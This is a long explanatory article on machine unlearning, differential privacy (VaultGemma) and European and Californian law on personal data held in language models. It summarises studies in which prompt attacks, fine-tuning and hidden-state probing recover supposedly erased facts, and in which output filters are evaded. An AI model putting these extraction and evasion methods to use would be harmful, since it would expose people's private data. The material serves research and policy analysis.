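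The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on all 200 TOFU authors and then trained it to forget two of them. A second model wrote attack prompts in eight styles, such as role-play or a claim of authority, and rewrote failed ones. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer it revealed, and an attack succeeded if the score was above 0.2. The unlearning methods tested include two variants of NPO. SimNPO simplifies NPO's formula, and AltPO also rewards plausible wrong answers.

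| Method | Forget quality | Success with direct questions | Average over eight styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 77.5% | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 80.0% | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 80.0% | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 82.5% | 84.3% |
| None (original model) | | | 87.5% |

The 84.3% rate is for RMU, which had the lowest forget quality of the four before any attack. For the methods that had looked best, the rate was about 75% or less. The elaborate styles also added little, since direct questions did about as well as the average. The high forget quality scores may therefore be evidence of a weak 40-question test more than of clever attacks.

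The success rates probably overstate what the models remembered. A reply can score 0.2 with only a small part of the answer, and some answers are easy to guess. In the paper's example, the attack recovers the birthplace of an invented author whose surname contains the name of the country. When a person checked ten replies, two that had been counted as leaks were plausible but wrong, and one real leak had not been counted. The ten replies were chosen for variety, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate.

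The original model's 87.5% shows how much the attack can extract from a model that still has the facts. To separate memories from guesses, a tester also needs the rate for a model retrained without data on the two authors. The study still weakens a developer's claim that a high forget quality proves users can't get at deleted facts.

### Methods with better results

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) found that RMU and TAR (a method designed to survive tampering) largely resisted attempts to recover hazardous knowledge by rewording the request. It also found that the format of unlearned models' answers generally did not conceal retained knowledge, although RMU's results varied markedly with the format.

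Neither method offers the same protection against someone who can train the model. Deeb and Roger recovered most of what RMU had suppressed, and they note that TAR's developers found it vulnerable to fine-tuning that takes little compute and trains only a small set of weights. Deeb and Roger also defeated RepNoise, another method designed to resist fine-tuning, after trying many training settings. These results support a claim of protection against users of a closed chatbot, but not against customers with fine-tuning access or people who download the model.

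A newer method, PINT, comes closer to the retrained model. *Forget What Comes Next* (November 2026) reports that on MUSE's news articles, PINT reduced word-for-word recitation to the retrained model's level while keeping 91% of the original model's utility. On questions about the articles, no method in the comparison reached the retrained model's level of forgetting while keeping more than two thirds of the original utility. The recitation result matters more for a memorized string, but MUSE measures recitation with ordinary prompts, so the result doesn't show what fine-tuning or a search of the hidden states would recover.

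According to the July 2026 survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, no standard benchmark tests unlearned models against attackers who have the weights and adapt to the method used. Developers can therefore choose which attacks to report. A reasonable minimum for any claim of removal would be to split the erased data as Deeb and Roger did and to test the model with the logit lens and restricted greedy decoding.

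Unlearning can also create a new privacy risk by revealing whom it was meant to protect. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes an attack that first identifies whom or what a model was made to forget, then reconstructs the questions used to erase it. The attack recovered 86% to 95% of those questions on three benchmarks, including 87% on TOFU. An attacker who learned that a developer had erased one person's address would know whose data to look for.

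### Going back to a saved copy

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. A checkpoint saved before the model first saw a string can't contain that string. If the developer returns to that checkpoint and repeats the rest of the training without the string, the result is equivalent to a model retrained from scratch without it, and no attack can recover the string because the model never saw it.

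How much training the developer has to repeat depends on when the string first appeared. If it appeared once, at a random point, the developer has to repeat half the training on average. But a string that appeared once is seldom memorized. With n copies scattered at random, the first comes on average 1/(n + 1) of the way through. Wei and colleagues could reliably tell from their larger model which biographies it had been trained on 64 times. For a string with 64 copies, the developer would have to repeat more than 98% of the training on average. Going back therefore saves the least training for the strings most likely to leak. The developer also has to find every copy, and then redo the chat and refusal training.

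Checkpoints are much more useful for data added late. A company that fine-tuned a model on its customers' messages can return to the original model and repeat the fine-tuning without one customer's messages, which takes perhaps a few hours. It can then say it has removed those messages, as long as the pretraining data contained no copy of them.

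## VaultGemma: a model trained to limit what it memorizes

Unlearning starts with a model that has already memorized something, but a developer can also limit how much a model learns from any one passage during training, which leaves less to remove or hide afterwards. Google did this with VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, released in September 2025, whose weights anyone can download. According to the model's information page, Google's *vaultgemma 1b*, Google released only the pretrained version, so there is no refusal training to get around.

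### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any one record. For VaultGemma, the computation is the whole of pretraining and the result is the finished model. A record is one training sequence of 1,024 tokens, or about 750 English words. Let D be the training data and D′ the same data with one sequence blanked out. For every such pair and every possible outcome S,

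Pr[training on D gives S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives S] + δ

and the same with D and D′ exchanged.

The condition for unlearning has the same form as the one for differential privacy, but it applies to a single forget set after training. Differential privacy covers every sequence before anyone asks for a deletion, so a developer asked to delete one sequence already has a model close to one retrained without it.

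Epsilon (ε) sets how far the two probabilities may differ. At zero they would be equal, and the model could learn nothing from its data. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for outcomes that break the limit. In the technical report *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) give an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10^−10, or about one in nine billion. If every breach exposed a whole sequence, that would mean one or two of the roughly 13 billion training sequences. But when the method Google used exceeds the limit, it tends to do so only slightly.

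The inequality applies to the model itself, so it also limits what an attacker can learn from the model. The limit holds even if the attacker supplies the opening words, samples a million replies, reads the hidden states or fine-tunes the model on unrelated text.

### What an epsilon of 2 allows

Suppose an observer wants to know whether a certain sequence was in the training data. Seeing the model multiplies the observer's odds that it was by the ratio of the two probabilities in the formula. Ignoring δ, that ratio must be between e^-2 and e^2, or about 1/7.4 and 7.4.

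| Belief before seeing the model | Highest possible belief after | Lowest possible belief after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 0.14% |
| 10% | 45% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 88% | 12% |

A shift from 50% to 88% is considerable, so the guarantee does not fully hide whether a sequence was in the data. It protects a random secret much better, because the attacker has to pick the right string from billions. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that the chance of extracting a secret is at most

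δ + e^ε × (chance of guessing it)

If the invented ten-digit phone number from the start of this reference appeared in a single training sequence, this would come to about 8.5 × 10^−10, or one in 1.2 billion. The refusing model in that example gave the number 82% of the time when an attacker supplied the opening words. With VaultGemma, an attacker who already knew the area code would have at most a one in 1.4 million chance of getting the number.

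### Clipping, noise and accounting

In ordinary training, the program calculates a gradient for each sequence in a batch. The gradient is a list of numbers describing how to change the weights to make that sequence more probable. The program then adjusts the weights using the average of these gradients. Differentially private training adds three things to this procedure.

The program begins by clipping each gradient. If g is the gradient, ‖g‖ its length and C a fixed limit, the clipped gradient is

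g × min(1, C/‖g‖)

A sequence with a strange string in it might have a gradient five times as long as the limit, C. The program would then divide that gradient by five. Because it shortens every gradient that exceeds the limit, no sequence can contribute a gradient longer than C to a weight update.

The program then adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients. For VaultGemma, the typical size of the noise in any one direction was 0.61 times C, and the average batch had about 518,000 sequences. If 10,000 of them push the weights the same way because they share a point of grammar, their combined effect can be as large as 10,000 times C, which is far larger than the noise. A phone number that appears in only one sequence contributes at most C, which is not much more than the noise.

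Finally, the developer has to track the total privacy loss, because each training step can reveal a little about the sequences in it and VaultGemma's training had 100,000 steps. Google drew each batch at random. By the report's figures, a given sequence had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any one batch, so it was used about four times on average in the whole run. The protection is stronger because an observer doesn't know which steps used the sequence. Accounting software combines all this into a total ε and δ, and the developer adds enough noise to keep the total within the promised limit. Planted canaries can help check that the training software provides the calculated protection.

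### A phone number on many pages

The guarantee covers one sequence. If a phone number appears in k sequences, VaultGemma's training data differs by k sequences from that of a model trained without the number. The standard calculation then multiplies ε by k and also increases the allowance δ. The limits for the ten-digit number are as follows.

| Training sequences containing the number | Highest chance of extraction the guarantee allows |
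|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 5 | 1 in 390,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 7,100 |
| 10 | 5.7% |
| 12 or more | No useful limit |

These are upper bounds, and the real risk is probably far lower, but they show how quickly the formal protection disappears as the number of copies grows. The row for seven is relevant because Google sampled some documents into the training data up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. The guarantee counts each copy as a separate sequence, so a number on a single web page may have a weaker guarantee than the published ε suggests. Copies within the same 1,024-token sequence count only once.

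Google acknowledges this in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*. Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but that it can generally provide information that many sequences contain. They add that a guarantee for each user would be better where a developer can tell whose data is whose, which is seldom possible for web text.

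VaultGemma's ε therefore supports the claim that no single passage had much influence on the model. To promise that the model can't reveal a particular person's phone number, the developer would also need to know how often the number occurs in the training data. The guarantee is weakest for the often-repeated strings that models are most likely to memorize.

### Google's test and a harder one

To test VaultGemma for memorization, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues took about a million passages at random from the training data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and compared its continuation with the next 50. They found no exact matches and no near matches, which they defined as differing by at most 10%. All the Gemma models trained without differential privacy had shown some memorization.

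None of a million randomly chosen passages matched, so the true rate for such passages is probably below three in a million. However, most passages in a large collection occur only once or a few times, and even ordinary models seldom memorize those.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, a 2026 workshop paper, Diwan, Wang and Alabi chose 14,460 passages that a model was more likely to have memorized. The passages came from the Pile, a public collection of text. Each occurred there at least five times, had only one continuation after its first 50 tokens, and did not merely repeat itself. The table shows how often each model completed the passage on its first try.

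| Model | Exact matches | Matches with up to 10% of tokens different |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% |

With five tries, VaultGemma's rate of exact matches rose to 9.8%. When the continuation had to be 75 tokens long, it fell to 4.3%.

Diwan and colleagues could not confirm that these passages were in VaultGemma's training data and had no comparison model trained without them. Some of the 7.6% may be standard wording that a good model could complete without having seen the passage. But in one example, VaultGemma completed the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a code of random-looking characters that it could not have guessed, so it had memorized at least some repeated strings.

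Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that this does not violate Google's guarantee, which offers little protection for strings with many copies. Still, it shows that a result of zero on random passages is poor evidence that a model memorizes nothing.

The paper's comparison can't establish its claim that private training reduced memorization by about 30%. Gemma 2 2B was trained on similar data but has more than twice as many parameters, and larger models memorize more. Llama 3.2 1B is about the same size but was trained on different data. VaultGemma is also generally weaker, so it would complete fewer predictable passages even if it had memorized as much.

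Diwan and colleagues also gave VaultGemma 200 prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names, and report that two replies contained details of real people. They don't treat this as proof of memorization. The 1% rate also means little, because the paper lists only six sentence openings and ten names. These make 60 different prompts, and with greedy decoding, repeating a prompt gives the same reply.

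### What the guarantee costs

Private training made VaultGemma much less capable than a recent ordinary model of its size. The table gives scores, in percent, from Google's own tests.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Easy school science (ARC-e) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a scene continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
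| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

According to Google, VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. It loses the most on trivia, as one would expect from a method that limits what a model can learn from a few passages.

VaultGemma also needed far more training. Its batch size multiplied by its number of steps gives about 53 trillion tokens, including repeats, compared with 2 trillion for Gemma 3 1B. Unlike VaultGemma, Gemma 3 also learned from a larger model's predictions, so privacy may not account for the whole gap in scores.

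In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that VaultGemma makes false statements where it lacks knowledge. They had several models write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and used a program to check each claim against the real article. By this check, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, although the real articles did not exist when it was trained.

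In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts. With an ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of them, even when each fact appeared 900 times. VaultGemma evidently did learn some facts at a much lower ε, probably because its huge batches reduce the effect of the noise. The privacy of a repeated string therefore depends on the scale of training as well as on ε.

### Fine-tuning falls outside the guarantee

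VaultGemma's guarantee covers its pretraining data but not data that a customer adds later. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned VaultGemma and three other small models on data containing planted email addresses and phone numbers. They then gave each model the text that came before a planted string and checked whether the string appeared in the reply. After ordinary fine-tuning, VaultGemma reproduced 6.3% of the strings that appeared 20 times in the fine-tuning data and 45.8% of those that appeared 50 times.

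The study also shows that the noise is necessary. When Noor and colleagues clipped the gradients without adding noise, VaultGemma still reproduced about 45% of the strings with 50 copies. For Gemma 3 1B, clipping alone raised the rate from 61.7% to 83.3%. With both clipping and noise, at an ε of 5, none of the four models reproduced any string in 9,600 attempts.

This protection cut VaultGemma's accuracy at sorting news stories into four topics from 89% to 48%. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 32%, about what guessing would achieve. A model that learned so little from its fine-tuning data is unlikely to leak it. Gemma 2 2B is better evidence that private fine-tuning can work, because it kept 74% accuracy on the sentence test, down from 87%, and still gave none of the planted strings.

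If a model had ordinary pretraining and only its fine-tuning was differentially private, it still contains anything it memorized in pretraining. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that calling such a model private therefore creates a false sense of security. A developer who advertises differential privacy should say which stage of training it covers.

### Cleaning the data before training

Most developers rely on less demanding measures, mainly removing duplicates and filtering out personal data before training. VaultGemma's data went through the same filter for "certain personal information" as Gemma 2's. These measures complement differential privacy by reducing how many times a string appears, which brings it closer to the single-sequence case that the guarantee covers. But removing duplicate pages doesn't help when the same phone number appears on pages that otherwise differ. A filter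 for phone numbers can catch those copies, but it risks overblocking, as an output filter does.

Google reports low memorization for its ordinary models. *Gemma 2* (2024) puts memorization below 0.1% and reports that 0.00026% of the memorized text contained less sensitive kinds of personal data, and none contained the most sensitive kinds. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report less memorization than in earlier models and no personal data in the memorized outputs. The software used to detect personal data applies broad rules, so it is more likely to overcount than to miss an ordinary phone number.

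These figures support the claim that the models rarely recite personal data from randomly chosen training text. They provide much less evidence about strings that appear many times in the training data. Google's test found memorization below 0.1% for the Gemma 2 family, yet Gemma 2 2B completed 10.9% of the repeated passages that Diwan and colleagues chose.

A developer can also limit memorization without adding noise, by leaving some tokens out of the training objective so that the model doesn't learn to predict every token of a passage. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss family of open models, also called Apertus, trained this way. It also describes tests on Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters, in which the method kept word-for-word recall low. The method gives no formal limit on what an attacker could extract.

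No developer appears to have announced a leading commercial model pretrained with differential privacy. VaultGemma was the largest open model trained this way from the start when it was released, and it is hundreds of times smaller than DeepSeek-V3.1. The public evidence about memorized personal data in the chatbots most people use therefore consists of test results and descriptions of filtering, with no equivalent of VaultGemma's ε.

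## OpenAI, European data protection law and blocking in place of erasure

People who ask a developer to delete their data usually can't test the model themselves, so they depend on what the developer tells them and on regulators who can demand more information. OpenAI's practice is unusually well documented because Europeans have filed complaints about it and a German court has ruled on what its models contain.

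### What OpenAI says about personal data

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources of training data: information publicly available on the internet, information from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide. OpenAI bases its use of personal information in training on "legitimate interests", one of the legal grounds in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. This ground doesn't require consent, but people can object for reasons related to their own situation. The developer must then stop using their data unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

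On another page, OpenAI writes that it works to reduce the personal information in its training data, to "train models to reject requests for private or sensitive information", and to minimize the chance that replies include such information. Its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, describe the same measures. The GPT-4 card of 2023 lists refusal training and the removal of personal information from training data where feasible, and the GPT-5 card describes filters that reduce the personal information in that data. OpenAI doesn't claim in these documents that the training data is free of personal information, or that refusal training removes any from the model.

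In its 2024 privacy policy, OpenAI warned that it might not be able to correct every false statement ChatGPT made about a person, because of how its models work. The person could instead ask OpenAI to remove their information from ChatGPT's output. This would suppress the information, but the model might still encode it.

### The names ChatGPT would not print

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not print one common English name. It would begin an answer, stop when it reached the name, and show an error message. Users and journalists soon found several other names that did the same. Some belonged to people ChatGPT had made false and damaging statements about, including an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the first name by mistake. The company restored that name, but others remained blocked.

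The abrupt stop points to a filter outside the model, because a model trained to refuse would normally have written a polite refusal instead of stopping mid-reply. The names also appeared normally in OpenAI's developer interface, which suggests that the company had changed the ChatGPT service and not the model's weights.

Such a filter is crude because it blocks answers about everyone who shares the name, and a website could include a blocked name to stop ChatGPT from discussing the page. It also reveals who is on the list. It may still be the fastest way to stop ChatGPT from repeating a false accusation, since it takes effect at once and doesn't require finding the accusation's source in the weights.

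### The noyb complaints

The GDPR gives people the right to see the data an organization holds about them, to have errors corrected and, in some cases, to have the data erased. In April 2024, noyb, a Vienna privacy group, invoked these rights against OpenAI on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. The group's founder, Max Schrems, told Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant.

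According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking all information about Schrems. noyb also complained that OpenAI had not properly told him what data it held about him.

The complaint has moved slowly. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the case, records that Austria's regulator tried to mediate in May 2024. OpenAI answered the access request in June, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. In September, the Austrian regulator decided it was not solely responsible for the case, and the complaint went to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European office. The Irish regulator passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The log still listed the case as pending in December 2025, and no decision appears to have followed.

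noyb filed a second complaint in March 2025, for a Norwegian man who had asked ChatGPT who he was. As Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* recounts, ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons. The story was false, but it gave the correct name of his hometown and the correct number and sex of his children. OpenAI later updated ChatGPT so that it stopped repeating the story. noyb kept up the complaint, arguing that the false information might still be in the model, where the man could not check. No regulator appears to have announced a decision on this complaint either.

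The model made up both the wrong birth date and the murder accusation, so neither complaint concerns a memorized secret. Retraining without any text about these two men would not reliably have helped, because a model that knows nothing about a person can still invent an answer. A model that no longer stores someone's phone number can also still print it if a user pastes it into the conversation or the chatbot finds it in a web search. This is a large part of the argument in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, in which Cooper, Bogen and colleagues warn lawmakers against treating deletion from a model as a way to control what it writes. Blocking may work better than erasure for an invented accusation, but it leaves a memorized phone number available to anyone who can get around the block.

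Italy's regulator has so far gone further than Ireland's. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, mainly over the legal basis for training, transparency and the protection of children. According to *OpenAI GDPR Compliance*, a guide from the compliance software vendor iubenda, a court in Rome upheld OpenAI's challenge to that decision in March 2026. The Italian case therefore offers little guidance on whether blocking can replace erasure.

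### The European test for an anonymous model

The right to erasure applies to a model only if the model contains personal data. In September 2024, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, whether a model does. The board answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. The opinion doesn't rule on any particular product, but national authorities are supposed to take the utmost account of it.

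The board considers a model clearly not anonymous if its developer built it to give out personal data from its training set or to imitate one person's voice. Other models may still have personal data "absorbed" in their weights. This is possible even though the weights are only numbers, because information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read. Models trained on personal data are therefore not automatically anonymous, and authorities have to decide case by case.

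A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data directly from it or obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. In both cases the likelihood must be insignificant for every person whose data was in the training set. The assessment considers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given factors such as cost, time and available technology.

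The invented phone number from the start of this reference would fail both conditions. The model produces it 82% of the time when someone with the weights supplies the opening words, and about once in 1,200 ordinary questions. Better refusal training would help only with the second condition. The EDPB makes the same distinction, noting that measures to control a model's output may have no effect on direct extraction and that an assessment of anonymity should also consider direct access to the model.

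The words "any data subject" also mean that a developer can't show a model is anonymous by citing a low average risk. Suppose a model has memorized the phone numbers of 100 of the ten million people in its training data. An attacker who picks a person at random has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, but the risk to each of those 100 people is high, so the model isn't anonymous. Luo and colleagues recovered almost no phone numbers by asking for people by name, but such results can't show that a model is anonymous unless the test also covers the strings most likely to be memorized.

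The board gives no figure for "insignificant". It does allow for differences in access, so a public model may need tougher testing than one that only a company's employees can use. It gives differential privacy as an example of a training method that can reduce the risk. It warns that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. The developer has to document the tests, and if the authority isn't convinced by the documents that the developer's measures were effective, it can find that the developer has failed in its duty to show compliance.

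The law firm Simmons & Simmons explains in *Do LLMs actually store data?* that a company building a product on someone else's model also has to check whether personal data can come out of it and, if so, whether the training was lawful. The board considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to a model's later operation if the model is truly anonymous and its operation involves no personal data, even if the original developer trained it unlawfully on personal data. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to claim that their models are anonymous.

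### Hamburg's opposing view

Five months before the board's opinion, Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) had argued the opposite in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), claiming that language models store no personal data. On this view, people can demand correction or erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but they have no such rights over the model itself.

The authority's main argument is based on tokens, the fragments into which a model splits text. The invented name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns how likely one fragment is to follow another. No fragment refers to a person, and the authority regards the links between fragments as patterns of language. It contrasts both with IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which the EU's highest court has treated as personal data because each points to a particular person.

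The same argument would imply that a text file holds no personal data, since it also stores a phone number as separate characters, none of which refers to anybody. The sequence identifies the person, and a model that gives each correct digit a probability of 0.98 has encoded the sequence. The authority is right that nobody can rebuild the entire training set from a model, and that a model therefore differs from an encrypted file with a key. But a model that outputs someone's phone number still exposes that person, even if it doesn't output most of the other text.

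The authority's second argument is about attacks that extract training data. It says a plausible detail may match the training data by coincidence, which is a fair objection that decoys and canaries can answer. It adds that an attacker needs the training data to confirm a result. It also argues that extraction takes disproportionate effort and may be illegal, and EU case law counts only lawful means that don't require such effort.

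These points were already somewhat weaker by July 2024, because Nasr and colleagues had published their $200 attack on ChatGPT eight months earlier. They needed a vast collection of web text to confirm their results, but someone who extracts a phone number can check it by calling. The legal objection is stronger against a person who breaks a chatbot's terms of use than against one who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

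The authority later made statements that are hard to reconcile with its paper. HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) tells Facebook and Instagram users that training data is "irrevocably incorporated" into AI models, and that current technology can't remove its influence. The two documents don't strictly contradict each other, because data can influence a model without being stored in it. But the law professor Pesch (2025) reports in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* that the authority expressly gave up its earlier view at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's training. Her account is second-hand and relies on two independent sources.

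### France accepts filters as second best

If a model contains personal data, the developer has to respond to requests to erase that data. France's regulator, the CNIL, has given the most detailed guidance so far on how to do this. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) treats large language models as generally not anonymous, because they can provide information about people, especially public figures. People's rights therefore extend to the model, although the CNIL accepts that cost and technical difficulty limit what they can demand.

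The CNIL considers retraining the most effective response, because it can erase data from the model itself. A developer may handle requests together in a periodic retraining. The normal deadline is one month, which the developer can extend by two months in complex cases, and it can use filters until the next version is ready. If retraining is disproportionate, whether temporarily or permanently, the developer can rely on filters instead, although the CNIL says they address a model's effects "without deleting data from the model itself".

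Whether retraining is disproportionate depends on how sensitive the data is, how much harm its disclosure would cause, and what retraining would cost the developer. In one of the regulator's examples, a public figure asks to be removed from a large language model that correctly describes the functions of public figures. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer can in principle refuse. In another, a model for insurers reveals how much one person received in a settlement, and the developer must in principle offer a solution. The regulator also mentions false accusations of crime as a harm that could justify an objection, which closely matches the Norwegian complaint.

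Filters are acceptable only if the developer shows that they work and that people can't get around them. ChatGPT's 2024 name filter would probably have failed this standard, since the same names appeared through the developer interface. GitHub's filter for copied code would have failed too, because users could get past it by asking for French variable names. The CNIL prefers general rules that detect any kind of personal data to a blacklist of people who have objected, partly because a blacklist can help outsiders work out who is on it.

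In the regulator's view, the most robust of these measures act on the system around the model, not on the model. This makes it hard for a developer to rely on refusal training alone. It also creates a problem for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the filter. The developer can provide the filter and require business customers to use it, but neither step will stop someone who wants the data.

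German practitioners gave similar views when their federal regulator asked for submissions in the summer of 2025. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026) summarizes 30 responses, more than half of them from business. Two thirds favored judging a model's anonymity by the risk in each case. One sixth thought a language model could never be anonymous, and another sixth thought it always was. On people's rights, 76% favored system-level measures, which included output filters and training a model to suppress personal data. Only 4% considered unlearning a usable option.

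The summary describes these system-level measures as "Symptombekämpfung", or treating the symptoms, and as the only practical option at present. It also records the view that effective deletion requires removing the data from the training set and retraining the model. These are the respondents' opinions, not the regulator's position, but they show that many of the people who have to apply the law already understand refusal training as suppression.

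Privacy can also be a reason to filter. Pesch considers models personal data and disputes developers' claims that removing data from them is impossible, arguing that removal is usually just laborious. But she accepts that a filter may sometimes be better, because deleting one person's data can make other people's easier to extract. Borkar and colleagues observed this effect with email addresses.

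### What California's statute covers

A 2024 amendment to California's consumer privacy law, Assembly Bill 1008, took effect in January 2025. It states that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed files and AI systems that are capable of outputting personal information. A developer therefore can't avoid the California law merely because the information is in model weights.

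The word "capable" may matter for refusal training. A model that refuses to give a phone number but outputs it after a thousand repetitions is capable, in the ordinary sense of the word, of outputting it. This is less clear if someone must first fine-tune the model or change its hidden states.

Under California's amended privacy law, a model can hold personal information, but not everyone in the training data has a way to have it erased. The law excludes much publicly available information, and its general right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the person who is asking. A phone number that a developer copied from someone else's web page may fall outside that right even if the model can reproduce it.

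### Two courts on what a model contains

In copyright cases, courts have had to decide what a model contains. GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians in Germany, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models don't store or copy particular training data, and that their weights only reflect what they have learned from the data as a whole. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich rejected this argument. It held that the lyrics were in the model, and that they were too long and complex for ChatGPT to have reproduced them by coincidence. The ruling was open to appeal.

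In July 2026, the same court ruled for GEMA again, this time against Suno, a company whose AI generates music. Rath reports in *Klage der Gema* (2026) that Suno has to pay damages. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court counted memorization in the model as a reproduction separate from the copying done for training and from the songs the service produced. It compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also loses detail but still contains the picture or song.

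London's High Court had reached a different result in November 2025. The photo agency Getty Images claimed that Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI, was an "infringing copy" of its pictures. The judge disagreed because, on the evidence, the model's weights had never stored the pictures. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

The Munich and London rulings may differ more because of their facts than because of the law, although The Freelance describes the Munich court as directly contradicting the London one. The Munich case involved lyrics that the model reproduced almost word for word, while the London court found that the model before it contained no copy of the works. Both outcomes are compatible with the idea that a model contains only the works it has memorized.

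A privacy case would raise the same factual question as a copyright case, but under a different legal test. A copyright claim requires a copy of a protected work, while a GDPR claim requires information about a person that someone could obtain by reasonable means. The Munich court's reasoning weakens one defense that a developer might use in both, which is that the weights do not contain the data because they do not store it as text. If weights can contain a song lyric in another form, they can also contain a phone number that way.

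### Is a memorized string in the model?

Legal scholars have debated this since before the rulings. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model literally contains the data it has memorized. If someone can extract a nearly exact copy of a work, the information needed to produce it must already have been in the weights, because the short prompt that draws it out doesn't contain it. This holds even though nobody can identify which weights encode a given sentence.

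Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, predict that courts applying copyright law will take a narrower view. Under the functional test they describe, a language model would contain a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They call this result unsatisfying as policy but the most likely one under current law. When they wrote, American courts had not ruled on whether a model is itself a copy of a work it has memorized, although more than a hundred copyright lawsuits over generative AI were pending.

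The two positions share an author and don't conflict, because the earlier one is about what the weights encode and the later one is about when the law would treat that as a copy. But they lead to different results for a model that refuses. On the first view, refusal training changes nothing, because the string is still in the weights. Under the functional test, refusal training could remove a legal copy without removing any data, by making extraction hard enough. The same weights might then be a copy when anyone can download them, but not when users can reach them only through a well-guarded chatbot.

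The International Center for Law and Economics, a research group that studies regulation, wants the law to focus on what a model writes. Its *LLMs Are Not Databases* argues that weights encode probabilities rather than records, that memorization is rare, and that privacy risk arises mainly when a model is used. It also notes that US federal privacy laws generally penalize the disclosure or misuse of data by particular kinds of organization, such as hospitals and banks. That account helps explain why the question has been more pressing in Europe.

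The brief's evidence that memorization is rare is weaker. OpenAI calculates a rate of about 0.1% from an early study of GPT-2, in which Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated 600,000 texts and confirmed 604 memorized passages. But they checked only 1,800 of the texts and confirmed memorization in about a third of those. They had picked the texts most likely to contain memorized passages, so a third would overstate the overall rate, but 0.1% is at best a lower limit.

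A phone number's digits are random, so a model can't produce the right number by completing a general pattern, yet ICLE also classes phone numbers among highly predictable strings with few plausible continuations. Even if memorized phone numbers are rare, they are the cases in which a model most resembles a database.

### Four claims that sound alike

Developers mostly make four claims about personal data. Each describes a different part of the process and so needs a different kind of evidence.

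| Claim | What it describes | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines | Replies to requests for private data | Refusal rates, including for repeated and reworded requests |
| We filter outputs | Text that leaves the service | Attempts to evade the filter on every interface, including with altered formats |
| We removed the data | Either the training data or the model | A search of the training data, or a comparison with a retrained model |
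| The model does not store personal data | The weights | Extraction tests by people who have the weights, using the most repeated strings and decoys |

Most of OpenAI's statements to users belong in the first row, though it also promises to reduce personal information in the training data. Its offer to remove someone's information from ChatGPT's output belongs in the second row, but readers could easily mistake it for the third. OpenAI made the claim in the fourth row in the Munich case, which it lost.

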